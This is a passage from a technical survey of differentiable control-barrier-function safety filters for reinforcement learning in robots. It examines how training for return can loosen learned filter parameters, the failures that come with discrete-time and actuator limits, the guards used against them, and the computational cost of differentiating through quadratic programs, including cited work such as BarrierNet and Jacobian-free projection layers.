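Learning the slope $\alpha$ can help the robot that was one metre from the wall with its proposal stuck at $(3, 2)$, when the best action was $(0.5, 2)$. The critic's gradient at the executed action $(1, 2)$ is $(-1, 0)$, so the derivative of the return with respect to $\alpha$ is $-1$. With a step size of 0.1, $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0.5, and the robot ends up executing the best action. But the proposal stays at $(3, 2)$, so the policy depends completely on the filter. Because the same $\alpha$ also applies farther from the wall, the speed limit at four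 metres drops from 4 to 2.

Changing the weights of the quadratic program moves a corrected action along the boundary, because the constraint holds with equality for any choice of weights. With the weight matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, the proposal $(3, 0)$ is corrected to $(1, 2\rho)$. In the example with the tilted ellipses, where $(1, 1)$ was the best safe action, training for return would raise $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5, which produces that action.

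Learning $h$ is riskier. If training can add a constant $c$ to the robot's measured distance, the speed limit becomes $\alpha(h + c)$. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $\alpha$ even at the wall, and a positive $c$ lets the robot drive through the wall. Errors in the dynamics model have a similar effect because they make the filter miscalculate how fast $h$ will fall.

### Why training for return loosens the filter

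Inside the safe set, raising $\alpha$ only adds permitted actions, so the best achievable return never falls, provided the filter acts continuously and crossing the set's boundary carries no penalty. Suppose the policy has found the best permitted action and that this action lies on the boundary of the safe action set. The critic's gradient there is $\nabla q = -\mu\,(L_g h)^\top$ for some $\mu \ge 0$, and multiplying it by the derivative above gives $\mu h$. This is nonnegative inside the safe set, so the gradient at each corrected state either increases $\alpha$ or leaves it unchanged.

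If the robot's reward is its speed and it always proposes a speed of 3, the filter is active one metre from the wall until $\alpha$ reaches 3. At 20 centimetres it stays active until $\alpha$ reaches 15, so visits near the wall keep loosening the filter long after it has stopped changing the robot's speed at one metre. In the *FAITH* experiment with a point on a line, a higher fixed gain also raised the return by letting the point leave its permitted range.

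Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately learned the slope in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*. One network proposes the action and another outputs a slope for each state. A final layer then enforces the resulting constraints by choosing among several candidate projections. The task was to steer a point past three obstacles while staying close to a simple command that headed for the goal and ignored the obstacles. The average cost in the table measures the distance from that unsafe command. An "adjustable" slope is one that the quadratic program may change at each step for a penalty.

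| Filter | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope 0.1 | 1,095 |
| Adjustable slope, reference value 0.1 | 574 |
| Fixed slope 10 | 379 |
| Adjustable slope, reference value 10 | 379 |
| Learned slope | 226 ± 95 |

Looser filters achieve a lower cost almost by definition, because imitating an unsafe command lowers the cost. The study reports no violations with the learned slope, but it counts a violation when an action breaks the learned condition, and a looser condition is easier to satisfy. The trajectories shown did stay clear of the obstacles.

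Zhao and colleagues prove that the system stays in the set $h \ge 0$ if $h$ is a valid barrier, the learned rate is zero at $h = 0$ and changes smoothly enough with $h$, and every state has a permitted action. They build the condition on the rate into the network by multiplying its output by $h$. They assume that every state has a permitted action, and nothing sets an upper bound on the slope of the rate with respect to $h$. The proof also assumes that the controller acts in continuous time.

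### When the controller acts in steps

A digital controller holds each action for a time $\Delta t$. Let the robot's position be $x$ with $\dot x = u$, put the wall at $x = 1$, and take $h = 1 - x$. If the robot always moves at the limit $u = \alpha h$, then after one step

$$h_{\text{next}} = h - \Delta t\,\alpha h = h\,(1 - \alpha\,\Delta t).$$

With $\Delta t = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 5$, the distance to the wall halves at each step. With $\alpha = 10$, the robot reaches the wall in exactly one step. With $\alpha = 15$, the filter allows a robot one metre away to move at 15 metres per second, and the robot stops half a metre past the wall even though the action satisfied the barrier condition when the filter checked it. A lower top speed does not remove the problem, because at 20 centimetres the filter still allows 3 metres per second, which carries the robot 10 centimetres too far.

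Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that stay safe between samples. One of them limits the slope to $1/\Delta t$, which is 10 here, and adds a margin for the curvature of $h$ along the motion. The robot's $h$ is a straight line, so it needs no margin. Suppose instead that it must stay between $-1$ and 1 metre, with $h = 1 - x^2$ and a top speed of 1. Then

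$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \Delta t\,\dot h - \Delta t^2 u^2,$$

and the last term can cost up to 0.01 per step. Requiring $\dot h \ge -10h + 0.1$ covers that loss. The price is small, since the filter now forbids outward motion from about 5 millimetres before the limit.

Actuator limits cause a separate failure. Suppose a filter keeps a car's speed at or below $\alpha$ times its distance from a wall, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s². At 15 m/s with $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter starts braking 30 metres from the wall and never needs more than 7.5 m/s². With $\alpha = 2$, it starts braking only 7.5 metres away, although the car needs 14 metres to stop. When braking is limited, the slope $\alpha$ determines which states the filter can protect, so the protected set can change even when $h$ is fixed.

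### Guards against a loosened filter

The simplest guard is to make an excessive slope impossible to represent. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) uses the discrete-time condition $h_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - \omega)h$, where $\omega$ corresponds to $\alpha\,\Delta t$. In two of its three designs, a neural network outputs $\omega$ through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The condition is part of a controller that plans ahead with a known model, and Q-learning trains the network together with the planner's cost for the final state.

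Dzhumageldyev and colleagues also penalize violations separately. The planner may relax a barrier constraint when it finds no other plan, and the learning cost then rises in proportion to the relaxation. In a task with one fixed obstacle, training lowered the cost of a run from 21,892 to 6,627. In a harder task with two moving obstacles and a fixed one, the untrained controller hit a moving obstacle. The trained one slowed down earlier and avoided it, and the learned $\omega$ for that obstacle had fallen. With violations penalized, training had tightened the filter, whereas training on return alone loosens it. Part of the improvement came from the planner's cost for the final state, which changed at the same time. There is no guarantee that a plan without relaxation always exists, so the trained controller can still violate a constraint.

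When $h$ is learned, the loss has to constrain the boundary of the safe set. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) penalizes a positive $h$ at sampled unsafe states and a negative $h$ at initial states that the safe set should contain. Another term keeps the rate coefficient in a range whose upper end is at most 1. These losses cover only sampled states, so training yields a candidate barrier that still needs to be checked everywhere else.

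A stricter separation trains the barrier without the task's reward. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) first learn a function of the state and action that predicts the worst constraint value still to come if the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. Its training target is the larger of the current constraint value and the best prediction available at the next state. The controller then picks the action with the best task value among those the function marks as safe, which is the rule Gros and colleagues recommended for Q-learning. This check needs no model of the dynamics.

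Even this loss partly favours a looser barrier. Its equation can have several solutions, so He and colleagues add a term that lowers all predictions and steers training towards the largest safe set. If that term has too much weight, the learned function could mark unsafe actions as safe. The version trained by reinforcement learning has no formal guarantee, but a second version, which learns from a known safe controller, has one if the learning error stays below a known bound and the constraints are tightened to match.

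A learned dynamics model can be fitted to measured motion rather than to return, which removes the incentive to make it optimistic. The model still makes errors, but a margin can absorb them. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* measures prediction errors on runs not used to fit the model and keeps only the part of each error that would change the barrier's value. It sets the margin to a high quantile of these errors, so the margin does not cover rare larger ones. The margin is known before policy training starts, and its size was a useful warning sign. It was small on the cart-pole tasks, where the filter prevented every violation, and large on the walking robots, where the filter failed.

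The slope can also change during operation. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025), a set of neural networks predicts the risk and progress of many candidate slopes over a short horizon. The method rejects a candidate if the networks' predictions differ too much or the predicted risk is too high, then applies the remaining candidate with the most predicted progress. Kim and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if each slope is valid over its horizon and the horizons overlap. The networks only estimate validity, so the collision rate in simulation was low but not zero.

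### BarrierNet

Learned barrier parameters inside a differentiable filter go back at least to Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*. Their network ends in a quadratic program that is trained along with the rest. Earlier layers supply the reference action, the weights and a positive factor $p$ that multiplies the rate function and can change with the surroundings. For a robot steered by acceleration, the layer uses two nested conditions:

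$$\psi = \dot h + p_1 h, \qquad \dot\psi + p_2\,\psi \ge 0.$$

The filter protects the states where both $h$ and $\psi$ are non-negative. The learned $p_1$ therefore affects the protected set, just as $\alpha$ did for the braking car.

Xiao and colleagues trained the network to imitate a controller that already respected the constraints. This limits the incentive to loosen the filter, because moving closer to an obstacle than the controller did would not reduce the imitation loss.

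In the first of three simulated tasks, cars from two roads merged into one lane and had to keep at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. The exact optimal controller took 30 seconds to compute, while BarrierNet, trained to imitate this teacher, took under 0.01 seconds. But when the teacher drove exactly at the limit, BarrierNet's gap sometimes dropped slightly below 1.8 seconds, because the filter checked the condition only at sample times. With a more cautious teacher, all ten trained networks kept the gap at 1.8 seconds or more. An ordinary network without the filter violated the limit with both teachers.

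In the second task, a wheeled robot had to get past a round obstacle, and the networks were trained on 100 example trajectories. BarrierNet followed the teacher's path closely. A network with a fixed barrier filter was also safe but took a much wider path, and the ordinary network collided. When the obstacle was larger than in training, both filtered networks still avoided it. In the third task, a robot moving in three dimensions passed a box-like obstacle safely, though it copied the teacher's actions less accurately.

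BarrierNet's theorem guarantees safety for any learned factors that are positive and Lipschitz continuous, so the guarantee does not depend on how well training went. The guarantee also requires the quadratic program to have a solution and the filter to act continuously. In the navigation experiments, the program departs from the theorem by setting the term $\dot p_1 h$, which comes from differentiating $\psi$, to zero even though $p_1$ changes as the robot moves. While $p_1$ is falling, the enforced constraint is looser than the theorem's.

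### A robust layer that learns the dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) keeps $h$ and $\alpha$ fixed and learns the disturbance, the part of the dynamics that the model misses. Each component of the disturbance is estimated by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for the worst disturbance within, for example, two standard deviations of the prediction. SAC trains the policy through this filter, with a critic that takes executed actions as input.

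They compared this with SAC that treated the filter as part of the environment, using ten seeds per method. Differentiating through the filter helped only slightly when a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among round obstacles. It helped much more in a line of five cars, where the policy controlled the fourth and had to save effort without hitting its neighbours. The filter could make that car brake or accelerate abruptly, and the version that treated the filter as part of the environment failed to learn a useful policy in several runs. Markgraf and colleagues found the opposite ranking with TD3 on most of their tasks, but SAC's random proposals give it a signal that a deterministic policy lacks. Generating extra training data from the learned dynamics gave the fastest learning on the robot task. No method violated a constraint in these experiments.

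A policy trained through a barrier also learns where that barrier was during training. Emam and colleagues tested trained policies on 200 new arrangements of obstacles. In a variant they call modular, the critic's target uses the next proposed action unfiltered, so the critic values each state as if no obstacles lay ahead. The actor's update also leaves out the filter, but the filter still corrects every action before it reaches the robot.

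| Training | Wheeled robot, goals reached | Planar quadrotor, goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Filter in the environment | 21% | 34% |
| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
| Modular variant | 63% | 69% |

The ordinary critics had learned low values for the places where obstacles stood during training. The modular variant has to extrapolate values for actions that the filter never lets through. This would be a serious flaw in many tasks, but here the reward depended only on the goal, and the extrapolation evidently did little harm.

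After learning, the filter's guarantee holds if the true disturbance lies inside the estimated range and the filter runs often enough. A range of two standard deviations covers about 95% of cases at a single state if the statistical model is right, which is much weaker than covering every state in a long run. The filter may also relax the constraint when no action satisfies it.

### Tuning a controller and its filter together

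The most explicit joint tuning so far is for linear systems with linear controllers. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen and colleagues optimize the feedback gain $K$ in $u = -Kx$, the slope $\alpha$ and the weight matrix, but keep $h$ fixed. They do this because a filter can stop a system at the edge of an obstacle even when the controller alone would reach the goal.

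Training simulates the filtered system from a batch of 512 starting points. It minimizes the squared distance from the goal at the end plus a tenth of the squared distance accumulated along the way. With one constraint, the filter has a closed form, so the program can differentiate the whole simulation without differentiating through a solver. For several obstacles, the method merges the barriers into a single smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them, so its safe set lies inside the true one.

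An arbitrary gradient step could produce a gain $K$ that makes the unfiltered system unstable. To prevent this, the method trains $K$ together with a matrix that defines a quadratic energy function, and requires the energy to fall along every unfiltered trajectory. This requirement is written as a list of inequalities, along with the requirements that the weights and slope be positive. Each update then solves a small optimization problem that lets each inequality lose at most a fixed fraction of its remaining margin. This applies the discrete barrier condition to the parameters instead of the robot. If training starts with a stabilizing controller, every later controller is also stabilizing, even when the gradient estimates are poor.

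The three examples all use a point in the plane that sets its own velocity:

- **Inside a disc.** At first, the filtered system had two unwanted resting points on the edge, one of which attracted nearby trajectories. After training, all the plotted trajectories reached the goal.
- **Around one round obstacle.** One attracting resting point disappeared. Theory says that at least one resting point must remain here, and the trajectories suggest that it is now unstable, so the system almost never stops there.
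- **Among five ellipses in a box.** Three attracting resting points became none. Some unstable ones remained, and every sampled starting point led to the goal.

The proof covers the controller's stability only without the filter. The filtered system also reaches the goal in simulations, but this is not proved. In continuous time, safety holds for any positive $\alpha$, because the set $h \ge 0$ never changes and the velocity has no limit. But the simulations use steps of 0.02 seconds, for which the slope should stay below 50. It starts at 5, and the inequalities keep it above zero but set no upper limit. The disc's curved barrier also needs a margin between samples, which the filter does not include.

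## What does training through the layer cost at scale?

Jointly tuning a controller and its filter needed no solver because the filter had only one constraint. With many constraints, training through a safety layer usually means solving a quadratic program at every step of every trajectory, then solving a linear system in the backward pass to differentiate its solution. For a batch of 32 trajectories with 50 steps each, one policy update requires solving 1,600 quadratic programs and 1,600 linear systems.

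Markgraf and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps of TD3 on a single processor. Putting the filter in the policy instead of the environment made training take 3.6 times as long for navigation, 6.0 times for the pendulum, 12.0 times for the quadrotor and 12.3 times for energy management. They attribute the extra time to the derivative computations in cvxpylayers, and the ratio grew with the difficulty of the projection. Navigation has the simplest projection because the layer only has to keep the action inside a given set, without the zonotope containment check the other tasks need.

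The number of projections probably matters too. When the filter is part of the policy, every transition in a training batch needs one projection for the critic's target and another for the actor's update.

### When a formula can replace the solver

Mestres and colleagues consider it prohibitive to call a solver at every training step when many simulated environments run in parallel, especially on GPUs. With one or two barrier constraints, closed-form solutions make the solver unnecessary. For more constraints, Mestres and colleagues give a formula for the executed action, but it requires knowing which constraints are active, and ten constraints allow up to 1,024 combinations of active constraints.

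They therefore reuse the last combination while it stays valid. At each step, the program checks that the multipliers of the constraints assumed to be active are non-negative and that the action satisfies all the other constraints. It calls a solver only when a check fails. This saves work along a trajectory, but less for a batch of unrelated states from a replay buffer, because those states have no previous combination to reuse.

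### Splitting the projection into easy steps

In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) keep the full projection but reduce the computation in both the forward and backward passes. They train a policy by differentiating a cost function through known dynamics, so they need no critic. Their filter replaces the proposed action $u$ with the closest action $v$ that satisfies $Av \le b$, where each row of $A$ is the normal of one barrier constraint.

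They first add a slack variable for each constraint, which turns the inequalities into $Av + s = b$ with $s \ge 0$. Projecting onto either condition alone is easy. Davis–Yin splitting, an existing optimization method, alternates between them. Starting from any $y = (v, s)$, each iteration has four steps:

1. Set the negative slacks in $y$ to zero, and call the result $y^+$, with action part $v^+$.
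2. Compute $2y^+ - y$ and add $\zeta(u - v^+)$ to its action part, where $\zeta$ is a step size between 0 and 1.
3. Project the result onto the plane $Av + s = b$, and call this point $y'$.
4. Replace $y$ with $y - y^+ + y'$.

When $y$ stops changing, $y^+$ and $y'$ are equal, so the point meets both conditions, and its action part is the projection of $u$. The third step needs the inverse of $I + AA^\top$, but the program can factorize this matrix once per state and reuse the factorization in every iteration.

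For the robot with a speed limit of 1, a proposed speed of 3 and $\zeta = 0.5$, the iteration converges to $y = (1, -1)$, so the executed speed is 1.

### Replacing the inverse with the identity

Write one iteration as $y = T(y, u)$, where $u$ depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$. Differentiating this equation at the solution gives

$$\frac{dy}{d\theta} = \left(I - \frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial T}{\partial \theta}.$$

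Jacobian-free backpropagation replaces the inverse with the identity. The program iterates to convergence with gradient tracking off, then runs one more iteration with tracking on and differentiates only that last iteration.

Suppose the robot's proposal rises from 3 to 3.1. The first iteration after the change raises the executed speed from 1 to 1.025, the second lowers it to about 1.019, and later ones return it to 1. The exact derivative is zero because it includes all these iterations, while the shortcut gives 0.25 because it includes only the first.

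For $m$ action components, $c$ constraints and $p$ network parameters, Li and colleagues say that computing the gradient at each time step takes $(m+c)^3 + (m+c)^2p$ operations with the exact formula and $(m+c)p$ with the shortcut, up to constant factors. This comparison overstates the shortcut's advantage because it assumes that the exact method builds the full derivative matrix. A backward pass like OptNet's avoids the $(m+c)^2p$ term by solving one linear system for the incoming gradient.

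### A normal signal that should not be there

Li and colleagues do not calculate what the shortcut does to the normal direction, but the answer follows from their operator. The proposal enters $T$ only in the second step, multiplied by $\zeta$, and the third step then projects it onto the plane. The surrogate for the projection Jacobian is therefore

$$\hat M = \zeta\left(I - A^\top (I + AA^\top)^{-1} A\right).$$

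For one constraint with a unit normal $a$, the approximate Jacobian becomes $\zeta(I - aa^\top/2)$. It multiplies the tangential signal by $\zeta$ and the normal signal by $\zeta/2$, whether or not the constraint is active. The exact Jacobian of an active constraint leaves the tangential signal unchanged and removes the normal signal.

The shortcut can therefore free the robot's stuck proposal. When the proposal is at $(3, 2)$ and the best action is at $(0.5, 2)$, the gradient at the executed action is $(-1, 0)$. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the policy receives $(-0.25, 0)$, so at a step size of 0.1 the proposal reaches the limit after 80 updates and then continues to the best action. If the best action is at $(2, 2)$ instead, the gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the proposal drifts outward indefinitely, as it does when an algorithm omits $M$.

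The surviving signal is a bias, and it need not improve the return. The matrix $A$ contains every constraint, including those that are far from active. Give the robot a second limit, $v_1 + v_2 \le 5$, which has no effect on the proposal $(3, 0)$. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the surrogate becomes

$$\hat M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the gradient at the executed action is $(1, 0.2)$, the policy receives $(0.18, -0.04)$. The wall blocks the first component, so the update only slows the robot's forward motion, although moving faster would raise the return.

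The bias also depends on how the designer writes the constraints. Multiplying the wall's inequality by 10 leaves the safe action set unchanged but cuts the surviving normal signal from $\zeta/2$ to $\zeta/101$.

### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that training with the shortcut comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point of the true cost, in the sense of the Clarke generalized derivative. The theorem applies when the parameters move continuously along the shortcut's gradient, averaged over all starting states, while the experiments use the Adam optimizer with discrete steps and batches of 32. The stationary point can also be a plateau, like the one at $(3, 2)$.

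Its assumptions are strong:

- The rows of $A$ must be linearly independent in every state.
- States and parameters must stay in bounded sets, and the cost and the policy must be regular enough to differentiate under the averages.
- The policy's own Jacobian must be well conditioned, and the slack variables must contribute little to the mismatch between the exact and shortcut gradients.
- Gradients must not vary too much between starting states or over time.

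The first assumption fails in two of the paper's tasks. An agent that sets its acceleration in the plane has two action components, but it has to avoid three obstacles. Its three constraint normals cannot be linearly independent because they lie in a two-dimensional space.

The other assumptions appear to rule out an active filter. The proof requires the inner product of the exact and shortcut gradients to exceed $c\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the executed action and $c > 0$ does not depend on the direction of $g$. When a constraint is active and $g$ is normal to it, the exact gradient is zero, so the inner product is zero too, and no positive $c$ works.

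Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the slack variables is generally impossible to check analytically. They suggest that it might need to hold only on average over starting states, which could avoid the conflict, but they do not pursue the idea. As empirical support, they report a training run in which the shortcut's gradient kept a positive inner product with the gradient from unrolling.

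### Up to 100 quadcopters

Li and colleagues compared the shortcut with unrolling all the splitting iterations and with cvxpylayers, on tasks where groups of agents steer past two or three obstacles to their targets. The running cost measures control effort, plus speed for the agents that set their acceleration. The terminal cost is the squared distance from the targets at the end. The table gives the running cost, then the terminal cost; lower is better for both.

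| Agents | State, action dimensions | Shortcut | Unrolling | cvxpylayers | cvxpylayers, relaxed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sets acceleration | 4, 2 | 0.14, 0.0049 | 0.36, 1.01 | 0.23, 0.0013 | 0.33, 0.0006 |
| 6, set acceleration | 24, 12 | 5.19, 0.013 | 5.92, 0.11 | 5.46, 0.0006 | 5.39, 0.0006 |
| 5 quadcopters | 60, 20 | 23.14, 0.12 | 23.75, 0.066 | failed | 25.40, 0.032 |
| 50, set velocity | 150, 150 | 82.28, 0.75 | 117.70, 15.0 | 75.87, 0.13 | 76.28, 0.12 |
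| 30 quadcopters | 360, 120 | 172.07, 0.18 | 173.60, 0.89 | failed | failed |
| 100 quadcopters | 1,200, 400 | 795.33, 1.66 | failed | failed | failed |

Only the shortcut completed all six tasks. On the four tasks where cvxpylayers converged, it reached a lower terminal cost than the shortcut, and with the 50 velocity-controlled agents its running cost was lower too. On the other three, the shortcut has the lower total cost only if the terminal cost's weight is below roughly 20 to 25, and Li and colleagues do not state the weights. Small differences are also weak evidence, because the shortcut's running cost with 30 quadcopters varied by about 16 between random seeds.

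Unrolling and cvxpylayers are both meant to compute the exact gradient, but one mostly ended farther from the targets than the shortcut and the other closer, so these results do not show that the surviving normal signal helps.

With 100 quadcopters, unrolling and cvxpylayers failed because they needed more than the 16 gigabytes of GPU memory available, while the shortcut peaked at 2.0 gigabytes. With 30 quadcopters, the shortcut peaked at 0.24 gigabytes, cvxpylayers at 2.2 and unrolling at 4.0. With the 50 velocity-controlled agents, however, the shortcut needed 565 megabytes of GPU memory and cvxpylayers only 122, although cvxpylayers used over four times as much ordinary memory. The shortcut took the least time per training epoch throughout.

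With 30 quadcopters, cvxpylayers fit in memory, but training still failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the linear system from the KKT conditions, which can be so ill-conditioned that small errors grow as the gradient passes back through 50 time steps. For example, the limits $v_1 \le 1$ and $v_1 + 0.01\,v_2 \le 1$ are almost parallel. When both are active, the executed action is the corner where they meet, and moving the second limit by 0.001 shifts that corner by 0.1. The limits depend on the state, so the exact gradient contains this factor of 100. In the shortcut, the corresponding factor cannot exceed one half.

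The solver also flagged some quadratic programs as having no solution, especially for quadcopters. Relaxing each constraint with a large penalty fixed this in principle, but in practice it worked only for the task with five quadcopters. Programs with no solution would also be a problem for the splitting method, because its iterations would have nothing to converge to. Li and colleagues report that the trained policies' barrier values stayed positive in test runs.

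The tasks may also be easier to split up than one would expect from their dimensions. Each constraint involves one agent and one obstacle, so the projection for 100 quadcopters separates into 100 small projections, each with four action components and three constraints. Solving these separately would make the comparison fairer to cvxpylayers. Constraints that prevent collisions between agents would be a harder test of the shortcut.

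### Other fast layers

Markgraf and colleagues expect newer differentiable layers to narrow the gap in computing time, and they cite *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) as one example. Its projection layer also uses operator splitting in the forward pass, but it keeps the implicit derivative. It solves the linear system for that derivative iteratively, using only matrix-vector products, so it never builds or inverts the matrix. If the solver converges, the layer removes the normal signal just as the exact Jacobian does. After a limited number of forward iterations, the layer's output satisfies equality constraints exactly but inequalities only approximately, which matters for a safety filter because barrier conditions are inequalities.

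*CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) instead speeds up the solver itself. The software solves up to 16,384 quadratic programs at once on a GPU, stopping each one when it converges. In one learning task, training ran 4.6 times faster than with QPAX and 7.8 times faster than with Moreau, two other differentiable solvers. Small terms on the diagonal of the KKT matrix keep it invertible even when constraints are redundant, but they make the gradient approximate. This approximation is much milder than Jacobian-free backpropagation. For an active constraint with a unit normal, a diagonal term $\delta$ lets through only about a fraction $\delta$ of the signal along that normal, far too little to free a stuck proposal.

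Building the constraints can add computation. The layer in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* simulates a backup policy from each state and tracks how the simulated path depends on that state before setting up the quadratic program. These steps and the solve all run in JAX, a library for differentiable numerical programs.

Two other designs limit the number of iterations in advance. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the solver with about ten unrolled iterations and learns the quadratic program itself, so that training can favour programs that are easy to solve. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) projects planned paths onto equality constraints with a capped number of closed-form Newton steps. The cap limits computing time, but the layer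 may stop before the path satisfies the constraints.
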